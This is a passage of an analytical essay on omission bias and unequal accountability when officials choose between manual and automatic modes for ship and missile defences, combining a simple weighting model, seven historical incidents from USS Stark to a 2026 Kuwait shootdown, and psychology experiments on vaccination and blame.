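# Omission bias and unequal accountability in deciding whether to automate a defence under threat

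## What is being compared when officials decide whether to automate a defence?

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. It may matter a good deal in military defence, where an official often has to choose between two ways of losing people. If a person must approve every shot, some enemy attacks will arrive and kill people before anyone has approved a response. If a machine fires by itself, the defender's own weapon will sometimes fire at the wrong target and kill people. It is an open question whether officials, and the courts, legislatures and newspapers that judge them afterwards, judge these deaths equally. If they do not, accountability is unequal, because an official is held more responsible for one kind of death than for the other.

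Officials have faced the choice of whether to automate a defence for decades. In the late 1970s the US Navy developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun with automatic and manual modes that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without human help. A hypothetical ship makes the choice easier to see than any real one, because nobody has taken sides about it.

A hypothetical frigate is on a three-month patrol of a narrow strait. The enemy has anti-ship missiles on the shore, and friendly helicopters cross the strait every day. The frigate has a rapid-fire gun with its own radar and computer. In manual mode, the computer tracks an object, classes it as a threat and recommends firing, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the gun selects and engages targets without a person approving each engagement. A fleet commander ashore is the official who decides which mode the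 ship will use.

The case for automatic mode is mostly about time. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article published by the US Navy, describes guns of this kind as a last line of protection against threats seconds from impact, built to respond faster than a person can. Suppose a missile is within range of the frigate's gun for six seconds, and the operator needs five of them to read the screen and press the button. Manual mode leaves one second for firing.

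### Missed threats and false engagements

A missed threat is an attack that the defence fails to stop, whether because nobody recognised it or because the shot came too late. A false engagement is a shot at something that was no threat. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire (fratricide) for the US Congress, describes nearly the same pair as errors of identification, in which a shooter mistakes a foe for a friend or neutral, or a friend or neutral for a foe. Enemy-inflicted losses are the deaths and other harm caused by missed threats. Self-inflicted losses are the deaths and other harm that the defender's own system does to friends, bystanders or itself by acting wrongly, as in a false engagement.

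Switching to automatic mode trades one error for the other because it removes the operator's pause. That pause gives a missile time to arrive, but it also gives the operator time to notice that the object on the screen is a helicopter coming home.

The same trade-off appears in the rules about how much proof a shooter needs before firing. The Office of Technology Assessment sketched two curves, with deaths from friendly fire falling and deaths from enemy fire rising as precautions against friendly fire grow stricter. Total deaths therefore first fall and then rise, so the Office considered eliminating friendly fire completely an unrealistic and probably counterproductive goal.

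Where a defender should stand on those curves depends on what lies behind the defence. The study contrasts an aircraft carrier with the defence of a wide area. A single attacker who reaches a carrier can do enormous damage, so the carrier's defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it shows that it is friendly or at least harmless. Fighters guarding a wide area presume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, because further defences behind them will probably get another shot at any intruder they let pass. Wrongly shooting down a friend is equally bad in both settings, but letting an attacker through does far more harm at the carrier. The frigate's gun is like the carrier's defences because there is no further defence behind it.

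Friendly fire can sometimes be reduced without letting more hostile aircraft through. In April 2003 the news agency UPI described a simulated test of Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system. Friendly aircraft in the simulation strayed from their assigned paths for between 30 and 79 seconds, whereas hostile aircraft stayed off those paths for at least 90 seconds. A crew that waited 60 seconds before firing would have cut the likelihood of friendly fire by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. Better identification can have a similar effect. UPI also described a 1988 exercise in which Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones while jamming blocked the jets' identification signals. The share fell to 6 per cent once the signals worked.

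Improvements like these are worth having however one weighs the two losses, but officials must still trade the risk of one against the risk of the other. The frigate has far less than sixty seconds, and a Pentagon official told UPI that ballistic missiles also leave no time to bring people in. The same official suggested a partial solution, which is to restrict the system's settings so that it cannot target aircraft. The frigate might similarly exclude anything as slow as a helicopter, but it would then ignore a slow enemy drone.

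### Approving a shot and supervising a gun

Military lawyers and planners use more precise terms than manual and automatic. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects and engages targets without further intervention. The frigate's manual mode has a human in the loop, and its automatic mode would normally have one on the loop, with a sailor at the console ready to halt the weapon.

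Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In manual mode, the gun does not fire until an operator approves, so a slow response leads to missed threats. In automatic mode, it fires unless a supervisor stops it, so the same delay leads to false engagements.

US policy already allows the second arrangement. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a supervised system that selects its own targets as autonomous, and ordinarily requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems from this approval if they defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage objects such as missiles, not people. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the US does not require a human in the loop, although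 officials and commentators often say it does. The rules may have changed since, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Requiring an operator to press a button also does not guarantee that the operator makes a decision. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws this lesson from the loss of a British aircraft to a Patriot battery in 2003. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to trust the system implicitly. Poor operator training and extensive automation can together make a system fully automated in practice. If the frigate's operator presses the button whenever the computer recommends it, manual mode only delays the shots and prevents hardly any false engagements.

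### A simple model

To compare automatic mode with manual mode, the fleet commander needs two numbers. *E* is the expected number of enemy-inflicted deaths that automatic mode would prevent, and *S* is the expected number of self-inflicted deaths it would add. An expected number of deaths is the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome, so a certain loss of one life counts the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing ten.

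A third number, the weighting ratio *k*, is how many enemy-inflicted deaths the commander, or anyone else judging the decision, treats as equal to one self-inflicted death. Someone who weighs the two kinds of death equally has *k* = 1. Someone with *k* = 4 would accept up to four deaths from enemy missiles to avoid one death from the ship's own gun.

Let manual mode carry *A* expected enemy-inflicted deaths and *B* expected self-inflicted ones. The weighted loss is then

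- in manual mode, *A* + *kB*;
- in automatic mode, (*A* − *E*) + *k*(*B* + *S*).

The second is smaller than the first exactly when *E* is greater than *k* × *S*, so that is the condition for automating. *A* and *B* don't appear in it, so the commander only needs to know what changing the mode would do, not how dangerous the patrol is overall.

Suppose the chance of a missile attack during the patrol is 10 per cent and a hit would kill 40 sailors. The gun would fail to stop the missile 85 per cent of the time in manual mode and 10 per cent of the time in automatic mode. Automating then prevents 0.10 × 0.75 × 40 expected deaths, so *E* = 3. Suppose also that automating raises the chance of shooting down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard from 2 per cent to 12 per cent. That adds 0.10 × 10 expected deaths, so *S* = 1. An even-handed commander automates, and so does one with *k* =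 2. The two modes are equal at *k* = 3, and above that the commander keeps manual control. Keeping manual control results in two more expected deaths than automating, because the missile kills three more people and the gun kills one fewer.

Suppose a shaky ceasefire lowers the chance of an attack to one in thirty, and relief flights double the added risk to helicopters. The same arithmetic gives *E* = 1 and *S* = 2, so manual control is the better choice for an even-handed commander. Only a commander with *k* below 0.5, who minds a self-inflicted death less than half as much as an enemy-inflicted one, would automate, and that would add one expected death. Unequal weights can thus produce too little automation when *k* is above 1 and too much when it is below 1.

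| | *E* | *S* | Automate if | Choice at *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack likely, few helicopters | 3 | 1 | *k* is below 3 | Automatic |
| Attack unlikely, many helicopters | 1 | 2 | *k* is below 0.5 | Manual |

The model also covers rules that can be tightened by degrees. On the Office of Technology Assessment's curves, total deaths are lowest where tightening the rules one more step would let the enemy kill as many people as it would save from friendly fire. A commander with *k* = 3 would keep tightening the rules past that point until each life saved from friendly fire meant three more deaths from enemy action.

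Inferring *k* from a decision is difficult. In the first case, every commander with *k* below 3 makes the same choice, so a commander can be biased without the bias changing the decision. A commander who keeps manual control in that case may have a high *k*, or may be even-handed and think that the intelligence officers have exaggerated the threat. To distinguish these explanations, outsiders need to know what the commander believed about *E* and *S* at the time, as well as which mode the commander chose.

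Some effects of friendly fire that seem to justify a high *k* should be counted elsewhere in the calculation. The Office of Technology Assessment held that friendly fire damages morale and cohesion far more than a similar loss to the enemy, and that it can make soldiers too cautious afterwards. If a false engagement would make other gun crews hesitate, and some sailors would die as a result, those additional enemy-inflicted deaths should be subtracted from *E* before anyone applies a weight. *k* should then reflect only how differently a judge regards the two deaths after counting their further consequences in lives. The Office did not estimate this difference. It called the relative importance of a friendly-fire casualty and a hostile one "a difficult policy question", and expected people to find it hard to discuss dispassionately.

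### Three contrasts inside one number

When an automated gun shoots down a helicopter, a machine on the defender's own side causes the harm by acting. When an operator hesitates and a missile gets through, the harm comes from the enemy, and any fault on the defence's part lies in a person's failure to act. Someone who judges the helicopter case worse might be responding to any or all of these differences, which usually occur together but can occur separately.

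| What happens to the frigate | Act or omission by the defence | Whose weapon kills | Who or what errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun, in automatic mode, shoots down a friendly helicopter | Act | Own side's | Machine |
| The operator, in manual mode, shoots down the helicopter | Act | Own side's | Human |
| The operator, in manual mode, holds fire and an enemy missile hits | Omission | Enemy's | Human |
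| The gun, in automatic mode, fails to fire and an enemy missile hits | Omission | Enemy's | Machine |
| The operator holds fire and an allied ship's stray missile hits | Omission | Own side's | Human |
| The captain turns the ship and puts a crowded deck in an enemy missile's path | Act | Enemy's | Human |

The fourth row, where the gun fails to fire, is the most instructive case. The defender's own machine has failed, just as it did when it shot down the helicopter, yet the deaths are recorded as losses to the enemy. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the deaths of 28 Americans at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 to a software fault that kept a Patriot battery from engaging an Iraqi missile. If people dislike machine error itself, they should be as angry about the gun's failure to fire as about the helicopter, but if they are troubled by deaths at the hands of their own side, they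 should treat it much like any other enemy hit.

The contrast between own side and enemy concerns who does the killing, which is easy to confuse with who dies. The enemy missile kills only members of the frigate's crew. A false engagement might kill the crew of a friendly helicopter or the passengers of a foreign airliner. A commander who cares more about compatriots than about foreigners, and who has no view about acts, omissions or machines, would have a *k* below 1 for the airliner but a *k* of 1 for a helicopter with compatriots aboard.

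Which choice counts as acting also depends on the starting mode. If the frigate leaves port in manual mode, a commander who orders automatic mode has acted, and a helicopter lost afterwards results from that order. If the ship leaves port in automatic mode, the commander can cause the same loss by leaving the switch alone, and the order to return to manual counts as the act if a missile gets through. *E* and *S* are the same in both cases. Omission bias would favour manual mode in the first case and automatic mode in the second. Experiments that vary only whether someone acts therefore bear on one component of *k*, and whether that component favours manual or automatic mode depends on the gun's initial setting.

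## How have armed forces treated each kind of failure?

The hypothetical frigate resembles USS *Stark*, an American frigate with a Phalanx gun. On 17 May 1987, while the *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf, an Iraqi fighter pilot launched two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian vessel. The *Stark* fired no weapons, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

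Armed forces have investigated other failures of this kind, and also failures of the opposite kind, in which a defence shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. One hypothesis is that they punish people for omissions, for example by ending the career of an officer who left a gun switched off, but respond to wrongful firing by restricting when the machine can fire. Seven cases between 1987 and 2026 provide some evidence on whether this happens.

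### USS Stark

Three days after the attack, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters why the Phalanx gun had not fired. He said the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and that they were switching it to automatic when the first missile struck (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). By this account, Brindel had accepted a higher risk of missing a threat to reduce the risk of firing on the wrong aircraft.

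Commentators disagreed about whether that policy made sense. The military writer Harry Summers argued in *Stark Tragedy* that Brindel "would have been derelict" to use automatic mode, because friendly aircraft were so common in the region. But the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* cited unnamed industry sources who said that crews can program Phalanx in any mode to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket. If they were right, Brindel could have defended the ship against missiles automatically with little danger to slow aircraft.

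In their 1987 report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with the opinions blacked out, the Navy's investigators found that the Phalanx gun had been in stand-by, not manual mode, throughout the attack. The sailor assigned to operate it had gone to the toilet about twenty minutes before the missiles hit, and nobody had taken over. The gun had also sometimes failed a routine test because of a badly connected wire. Brindel knew about the fault but did not report it, because the combat systems officer had said that the gun would still work in an emergency and a new part was on order. The crew had not fired the gun, even for practice, since 22 March.

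The rest of the ship was no better prepared. At 9.03 p.m., with the fighter 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked permission to send the standard radio warning. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the officer in charge of the combat information centre, answered "No, wait". Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The pilot launched the first missile at about 9.07. An ensign telephoned the captain's cabin, got no answer, and had to ask the ship's second-in-command to get up from the weapons console before starting it. The missiles struck at about 9.09.

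During those minutes the ship never changed course, which mattered because Phalanx cannot fire in every direction. According to a U.S. Naval Institute analysis, the gun might have stopped both missiles if the crew had set it to automatic and turned the ship broadside to the attacker. The missiles may have come in along the edge of the gun's blind zone. Automatic mode alone might have saved nobody, so it would be wrong to attribute all 37 deaths to leaving it off to protect friendly aircraft.

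Fear of hitting a friend probably played some part. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, commanders in the Gulf were worried about mines and "political incidents", and Iraq was practically an ally. False alarms had an effect too. The sailor at the ship's radar-warning console had turned off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily.

But under the rules then in force, the Navy did not intend "to absorb a first attack", and most of what the crew failed to do could not have hurt anyone. Three days earlier, an Iraqi fighter had approached the destroyer *Coontz* in the same region. The *Coontz*'s crew asked the pilot for identification, turned broadside, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff, which decoys a missile's radar. The fighter never turned towards the ship. A captain could take all these steps without increasing the expected number of self-inflicted deaths,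 whatever the captain's *k*.

A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, gave them letters of reprimand instead, the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported. Both men accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness". Moncrief resigned and lost any right to a pension. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander only because he had been promoted to captain in January and needed three years in that rank to retire as one. This cost him about $100,000 in lifetime retirement pay. Kelso was lenient partly because the attack was unexpected and both officers had risked their lives to save the ship. The Navy also changed its rules of engagement for the Gulf after the attack.

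### INS Hanit

On 14 July 2006 Hezbollah fired an Iranian C-802 missile at INS *Hanit*, an Israeli missile ship off Beirut, and killed four sailors. The ship carried a system that could intercept missiles and aircraft automatically. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* the next day that the navy said it had left the system off because so many Israeli aircraft were in the area. The navy also said it would have switched the system on if it had known that Hezbollah had such missiles.

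Even if this account were complete, we could infer little about *k* from it, because the navy thought a missile attack so unlikely that *E* was close to zero. An even-handed commander with the same beliefs would also have left the system off to protect Israeli aircraft.

A later inquiry found a different immediate cause. According to Greenberg's *Officers reprimanded over Hanit vessel incident*, a junior officer who sincerely believed the ship was in no danger had shut down part of its defences and the main radar about an hour before the strike, without telling the ship's commander. Katz, in *Chief of staff*, says this was the electronics officer and the system was Barak, an anti-missile missile. The two accounts disagree about who turned off the defences and why, but both involve the same misjudgement of the threat. The navy's commander described the danger from C-802 missiles as "unrealistic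 and imaginary", although the inquiry found that the navy had once held information suggesting that Hezbollah had shore-to-ship missiles.

In the later account, instruments on two other Israeli ships picked up the missile, but the navy took it for Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. The navy's commander concluded that the missile would have hit even if everything on the *Hanit* had been working. Katz also reports the view that Barak could have destroyed the missile, which is hard to reconcile with the commander's conclusion. Perhaps the crew would also have mistaken the missile for jets and held fire. In automatic mode, Barak could have fired without the crew's decision, but it might also have fired at Israeli jets.

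Dan Halutz, Israel's chief of staff, reprimanded the commander of the *Hanit*, the commander of its class of warship and the head of naval intelligence. The *Hanit* commander's next assignment could not be a combat post. The electronics officer was removed from that job and could no longer serve on naval ships. All of them stayed in the service, and a senior officer complained to Greenberg that an incident this serious should not end with "such a weak response".

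For both the *Stark* and the *Hanit*, the first public explanation for not firing was concern for friendly aircraft, but investigators later found a more ordinary failure. Concern for friendly aircraft is a more creditable reason than an unstaffed station or an officer who acted without permission, so an estimate of *k* based on what officers say in the first week would probably be too high.

### The Patriot in 1991 and 2003

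The Patriot has failed both by not engaging a threat and by engaging the wrong target. In 1991, a missile killed 28 people at Dhahran after a Patriot system failed to engage it. GAO blamed a software fault, a small rounding error in the system's measurement of time that grew the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours of continuous operation, the radar was searching for the missile nearly 700 metres from the correct position. The Army had learned of the problem from Israeli users two weeks before the attack and had already written a correction, but the new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

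Restarting the computer would have cleared the error, and the Army had warned crews about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. Human omissions therefore contributed to these deaths along with the machine's failure. GAO nonetheless treated the case as a software problem, and its report mentions no punishment. The Pentagon spent some $3 billion improving and expanding the Patriot between the two wars with Iraq, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). It did so even though a congressional panel had concluded in 1992 that Patriots downed no more than four of the 47 Scud missiles in the Gulf War.

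The improved Patriot shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was the British Tornado whose two crew members died on 23 March. It was cleared to land and was descending towards an airbase in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Cove attributes this partly to the computer's criteria, which covered missiles worldwide, not just those in Iraq. Other safeguards also failed. The battery had not loaded one of its two sets of identification codes, the aircraft's equipment for the other set was probably faulty, and the battery's digital communications gear was still on its way from the United States. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it continued its descent.

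On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery, closer to the front, then also reported a missile and judged itself to be the target. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Several people had looked at the track before anyone fired, but their checks were not independent, because each report made the others look more reliable.

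US Central Command decided that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the Navy jet. The pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, did not want anyone disciplined and said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, focused on the Patriot system. MIT Technology Review reports that the Board called its operating protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, "largely automatic" and noted that operators had learned to trust the software. The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", with changes to the software, displays and training. The Army said it was modifying hardware, software and tactics.

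An even-handed adviser could also have recommended this restriction, although it looks like the one the hypothesis predicts. The coalition had deployed 62 Patriot batteries, in part because it overestimated Iraq's missile forces, and the Patriots shot down eight or nine missiles in the campaign. Fewer missiles meant a smaller *E*, and the large number of allied aircraft in the air meant a larger *S*. The Board also called the Patriot a "substantial success". Weighing those eight or nine interceptions against three allied deaths would require an estimate of how many people the missiles would have killed, which depends on where each would have landed.

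### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the attack on the *Stark*, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines its radars, computers and weapons, was working properly, and its recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship, and the captain ordered the ship to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, attributed the misreading to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack.

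The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct information from theirs, so "more operator involvement", the remedy that the Defense Science Board proposed for the Patriot, would not have helped the airliner. Fogarty's recommendations included a study of whether Aegis could show altitude more clearly on its large displays.

The Pentagon disciplined nobody. The captain later received a medal, the Legion of Merit, for the period in command of the ship, and American courts dismissed lawsuits from victims' relatives. The ship was operating under rules that the Navy had changed after the *Stark*, and every captain in the Gulf knew what had happened to Brindel. The revised rules probably encouraged captains to fire earlier. Overcorrection may therefore explain part of the shootdown, but it doesn't explain why the crew reported that a climbing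 aircraft was descending.

### USS Gettysburg

In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser's crew mistook two of the carrier's returning F/A-18 jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The two aviators in one jet ejected just before a missile hit it, and one had minor injuries. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

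Much of the equipment that should have prevented this was failing. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening, and the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been breaking down for weeks. The crew on watch did not know that the identification equipment was out of order. They believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", no one gave an order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

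The investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. They concluded that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, but added that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The admiral in charge of US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote of personally failing to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

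It is unclear whether the captain, Justin Hodges, was dismissed. Air Force Times reports that he "was relieved" in January 2025, which in the US Navy can mean either a dismissal or an ordinary handover to the next captain. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), an article on Military.com, reports that officials said Hodges was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also suggests a routine handover. It states that the Navy relieved the *Truman*'s captain for "loss of confidence" after a collision in which nobody was hurt, but includes no such statement about Hodges.

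A senior Navy officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved", but the Navy blacked out the names and the punishments. Some of the aircrew's accounts of the incident reached social media, and investigators found that these aircrew were upset by what seemed to be "a lack of accountability" and by the absence of any action to prevent a repetition.

The Navy has been more open about its repairs. The War Zone reports that the Navy found the identification fault affected other ships as well as the *Gettysburg*, and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

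### The American jets over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests missile batteries on the ground, and said the cause was under investigation. But two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot might have shot down all three. Janes, a defence publisher, describes that claim as uncorroborated.

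In the most recent finding, from September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data list all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire. This confirms the type of loss but does not settle whether a battery or a pilot fired.

New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* compares the Kuwait incident with the *Gettysburg* case and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The comparison is premature because a pilot may have fired the missiles, in which case the incident had little to do with automated defence. Automated defence also had little to do with the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, which CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) attributes to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

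### The cases side by side

| Case | System mode | Error | Deaths | Personal sanctions | Changes to the system or its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Phalanx in stand-by | Crew did not respond to an attack | 37 | Two reprimands; captain retired at lower rank; lieutenant resigned | Modified rules of engagement |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis working; captain ordered fire | Crew misread an airliner as an attacker | 290 | None | Proposed study of clearer displays |
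| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Running, with a software fault | System did not engage a missile | 28 | None in GAO's report | Corrected software; later upgrades |
| Patriot in Iraq, 2003 | Largely automatic; people made the final decision | Computers and crews took two allied jets for missiles | 3 | None over the US Navy jet | Call for more operator control; new software and tactics |
| *Hanit*, 2006 | Off | Officer shut down defences; navy dismissed the threat | 4 | Three reprimands; electronics officer barred from ships | None known |
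| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Captain ordered fire; identification equipment faulty | Crew took two friendly jets for missiles | 0 | Secret; captain left on schedule | Over $55 million of Aegis corrections; 15 training initiatives |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Disputed | Kuwaiti forces shot down three American jets | 0 | None known | None known |

### Do the cases fit the hypothesis?

The hypothesis best fits the punishment of individuals. Officers were punished for the losses on the *Stark* and the *Hanit*, where the defence did nothing, but nobody was punished for the airliner or the US Navy jet in 2003, where people fired at the wrong target. If anything, this is the reverse of omission bias, because those who failed to stop an attack fared worse than those who killed by acting. Military duty may explain some of the difference. The rules for the Gulf gave a commander "not only the right, but also the responsibility"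 to protect the ship, so a captain who did nothing had broken an explicit obligation.

Even so, punishment and leniency do not correspond closely to the distinction between acts and omissions. The most severely treated officer on the *Hanit* had acted by switching off a defence without permission, and the enemy inflicted the deaths that followed. The omissions before Dhahran led to no known punishment, although 28 people died. Kelso's reprimands concerned the general state of the *Stark*, so they cannot show how the Navy would have treated an alert captain who kept a working gun in manual mode to protect friendly aircraft and then lost sailors to a missile.

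The evidence about machines is weaker. Only the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 clearly led to a call for tighter human control. Even people who weigh all deaths equally would probably choose different remedies for the two kinds of failure. When a defence fails to fire, engineers try to make it fire more reliably, and when it fires at friendly forces, they add checks. Giving the Patriot less autonomy after Dhahran would not have fixed its clock error. Evidence of bias would have to show that the checks led to more deaths from missed threats than they prevented from false engagements. None of the investigators attempted that calculation.

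The *Gettysburg* case is evidence against both halves of the hypothesis. The ship fired wrongly, and investigators mainly criticised the captain's decision, although much of the equipment had failed. The Navy reports accountability actions against people, so the consequences were not only for the machine. It also repaired Aegis and retrained crews, but announced no reduction in what the system may do. On the available evidence, Hodges probably did not lose the command as a punishment, though this hardly affects the argument. Secrecy about the sanctions limits the argument, because accountability actions could include anything from a private talk to the end of a career.

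None of the seven cases is a confirmed example of a defence in automatic mode killing friends or bystanders with no human decision in between, which is the situation in which the hypothesis predicts that a machine will take the blame. A defender of the hypothesis could fairly object that the *Gettysburg* is the wrong test because a captain ordered the shots. But people also ordered or approved the firing on the *Vincennes* and at the Patriot batteries, and it is still uncertain who or what fired over Kuwait.

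### Why the cases cannot establish *k*

The weighting ratio concerns only how a death came about, but these cases differ in many other ways. The crew of the *Stark* had left posts empty and a known fault unreported, while the Patriot crews largely did what the Army had trained them to do. Even a judge who weighted the deaths equally (*k* = 1) would punish the *Stark*'s officers more severely, because they had been more negligent.

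The victims also differed. The missiles that hit the *Stark* killed American sailors, while the *Vincennes* killed civilians, mostly from a hostile country. If American authorities simply cared more about American deaths, that would produce the same difference in punishment. The cases are otherwise well matched, since they involve the same navy in the same waters in successive years.

Sanctions are also a poor measure of how much a death matters to the people who impose them. The enemy inflicted the losses on both the *Hanit* and the *Stark*, but at least four officers faced sanctions for four deaths on the *Hanit*, and only two did for 37 deaths on the *Stark*. That is about eighteen times as many sanctions per death on the *Hanit*. Because sanctions vary so much within one kind of loss, a difference between the two kinds in a sample of seven means very little.

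The sample also includes only cases that became famous because something went badly wrong. A captain who kept Phalanx in manual mode and met no missile was not investigated, and neither was one who used automatic mode when no friendly aircraft came near. Without knowing how often officers took each risk, we cannot tell how likely each choice was to end in punishment. Luck also affects how officers are treated. The second missile from the *Gettysburg* missed by an aircraft-length or two, and the same decision to fire might have brought a quite different response if the missile had killed two aviators.

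A useful comparison would pair cases with the same negligence, victims and number of deaths that differ only in whether the harm came from acting or from failing to act. Psychologists can construct such pairs, which do not occur in wars.

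## Is harm from acting judged more harshly than equal harm from not acting?

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a set of experiments in which participants considered scenarios where a child could die either because a parent acted or because the parent did nothing. Participants imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu completely but kill some children. They stated the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who cares only about the child's chance of survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000.

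Most participants would accept the vaccine only if its risk was well below 9 in 10,000. Among these reluctant participants, the highest acceptable risk averaged about 5 in 10,000, half the risk of the disease (Baron and Ritov, 1994, *Reference points and omission bias*). Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

These answers give the weighting ratio, *k*. Vaccinating prevents 10 deaths from flu and adds *S* deaths from the vaccine, so a parent is indifferent when 10 = *k* × *S*. A parent who accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths has *k* = 2, and one who accepts at most 8 has *k* = 1.25. A parent who accepts none has no finite *k*, because no number of flu deaths would justify even one death from the vaccine.

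A *k* of 2 describes only the reluctant participants, and it understates how unequally some of them weighed the two harms. If one parent stops at 9 and another at 1, their average of 5 gives a *k* of 2, but their individual ratios are 1.1 and 10.

The whole ratio can't be attributed to omission bias either, because a vaccine is meant to protect the child, and people may especially dislike harm from something meant to protect, whoever acts. The reluctance also depended on who would die. It fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill the same children who would otherwise have died of flu. On the frigate, the missile kills sailors and the gun kills a helicopter crew, so the commander is choosing between deaths of different people, the situation in which the reluctance was strong.

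One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Compared with doing nothing, vaccinating causes some deaths and prevents others. Someone who gives the deaths it causes twice as much weight as the deaths it prevents will accept at most 5 vaccine deaths for every 10 prevented. But as Baron and Ritov point out, loss aversion cannot explain why some people accept no vaccine risk at all, unless those people give the prevented deaths no weight.

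Reluctance also depends on whose decision it is. *A matter of perspective* (Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues, 2006) asked participants to imagine themselves as a patient, a parent, a physician or a medical director who writes guidelines. The flu carried a 10 per cent risk of death and the vaccine 5 per cent, so only people with *k* above 2 had a reason to refuse. Patient Care Online's *Making Theoretical Avian Flu Vaccine Choices* reports that, among the 2,399 participants, 48 per cent of those in the patient role chose the vaccine, as did 57 per cent in the parent role and between 63 and 73 per cent in the two professional roles. Imagining themselves as professionals apparently made people weigh harm from acting and harm from not acting more equally, although over a quarter still refused the vaccine. The researchers warned that internet volunteers may not take hypothetical risks seriously.

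Feeling responsible may be part of why people refuse to vaccinate. A workshop summary from the National Academies describes a study in which students became more willing to vaccinate a child when asked which decision they would want if they were that child.

### Blame and punishment

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied how people judge what somebody has already done, which is the task of an inquiry rather than of a fleet commander choosing between risks. In one of their stories, a tennis player called John knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it unprompted. John wants the opponent to fall ill in every ending.

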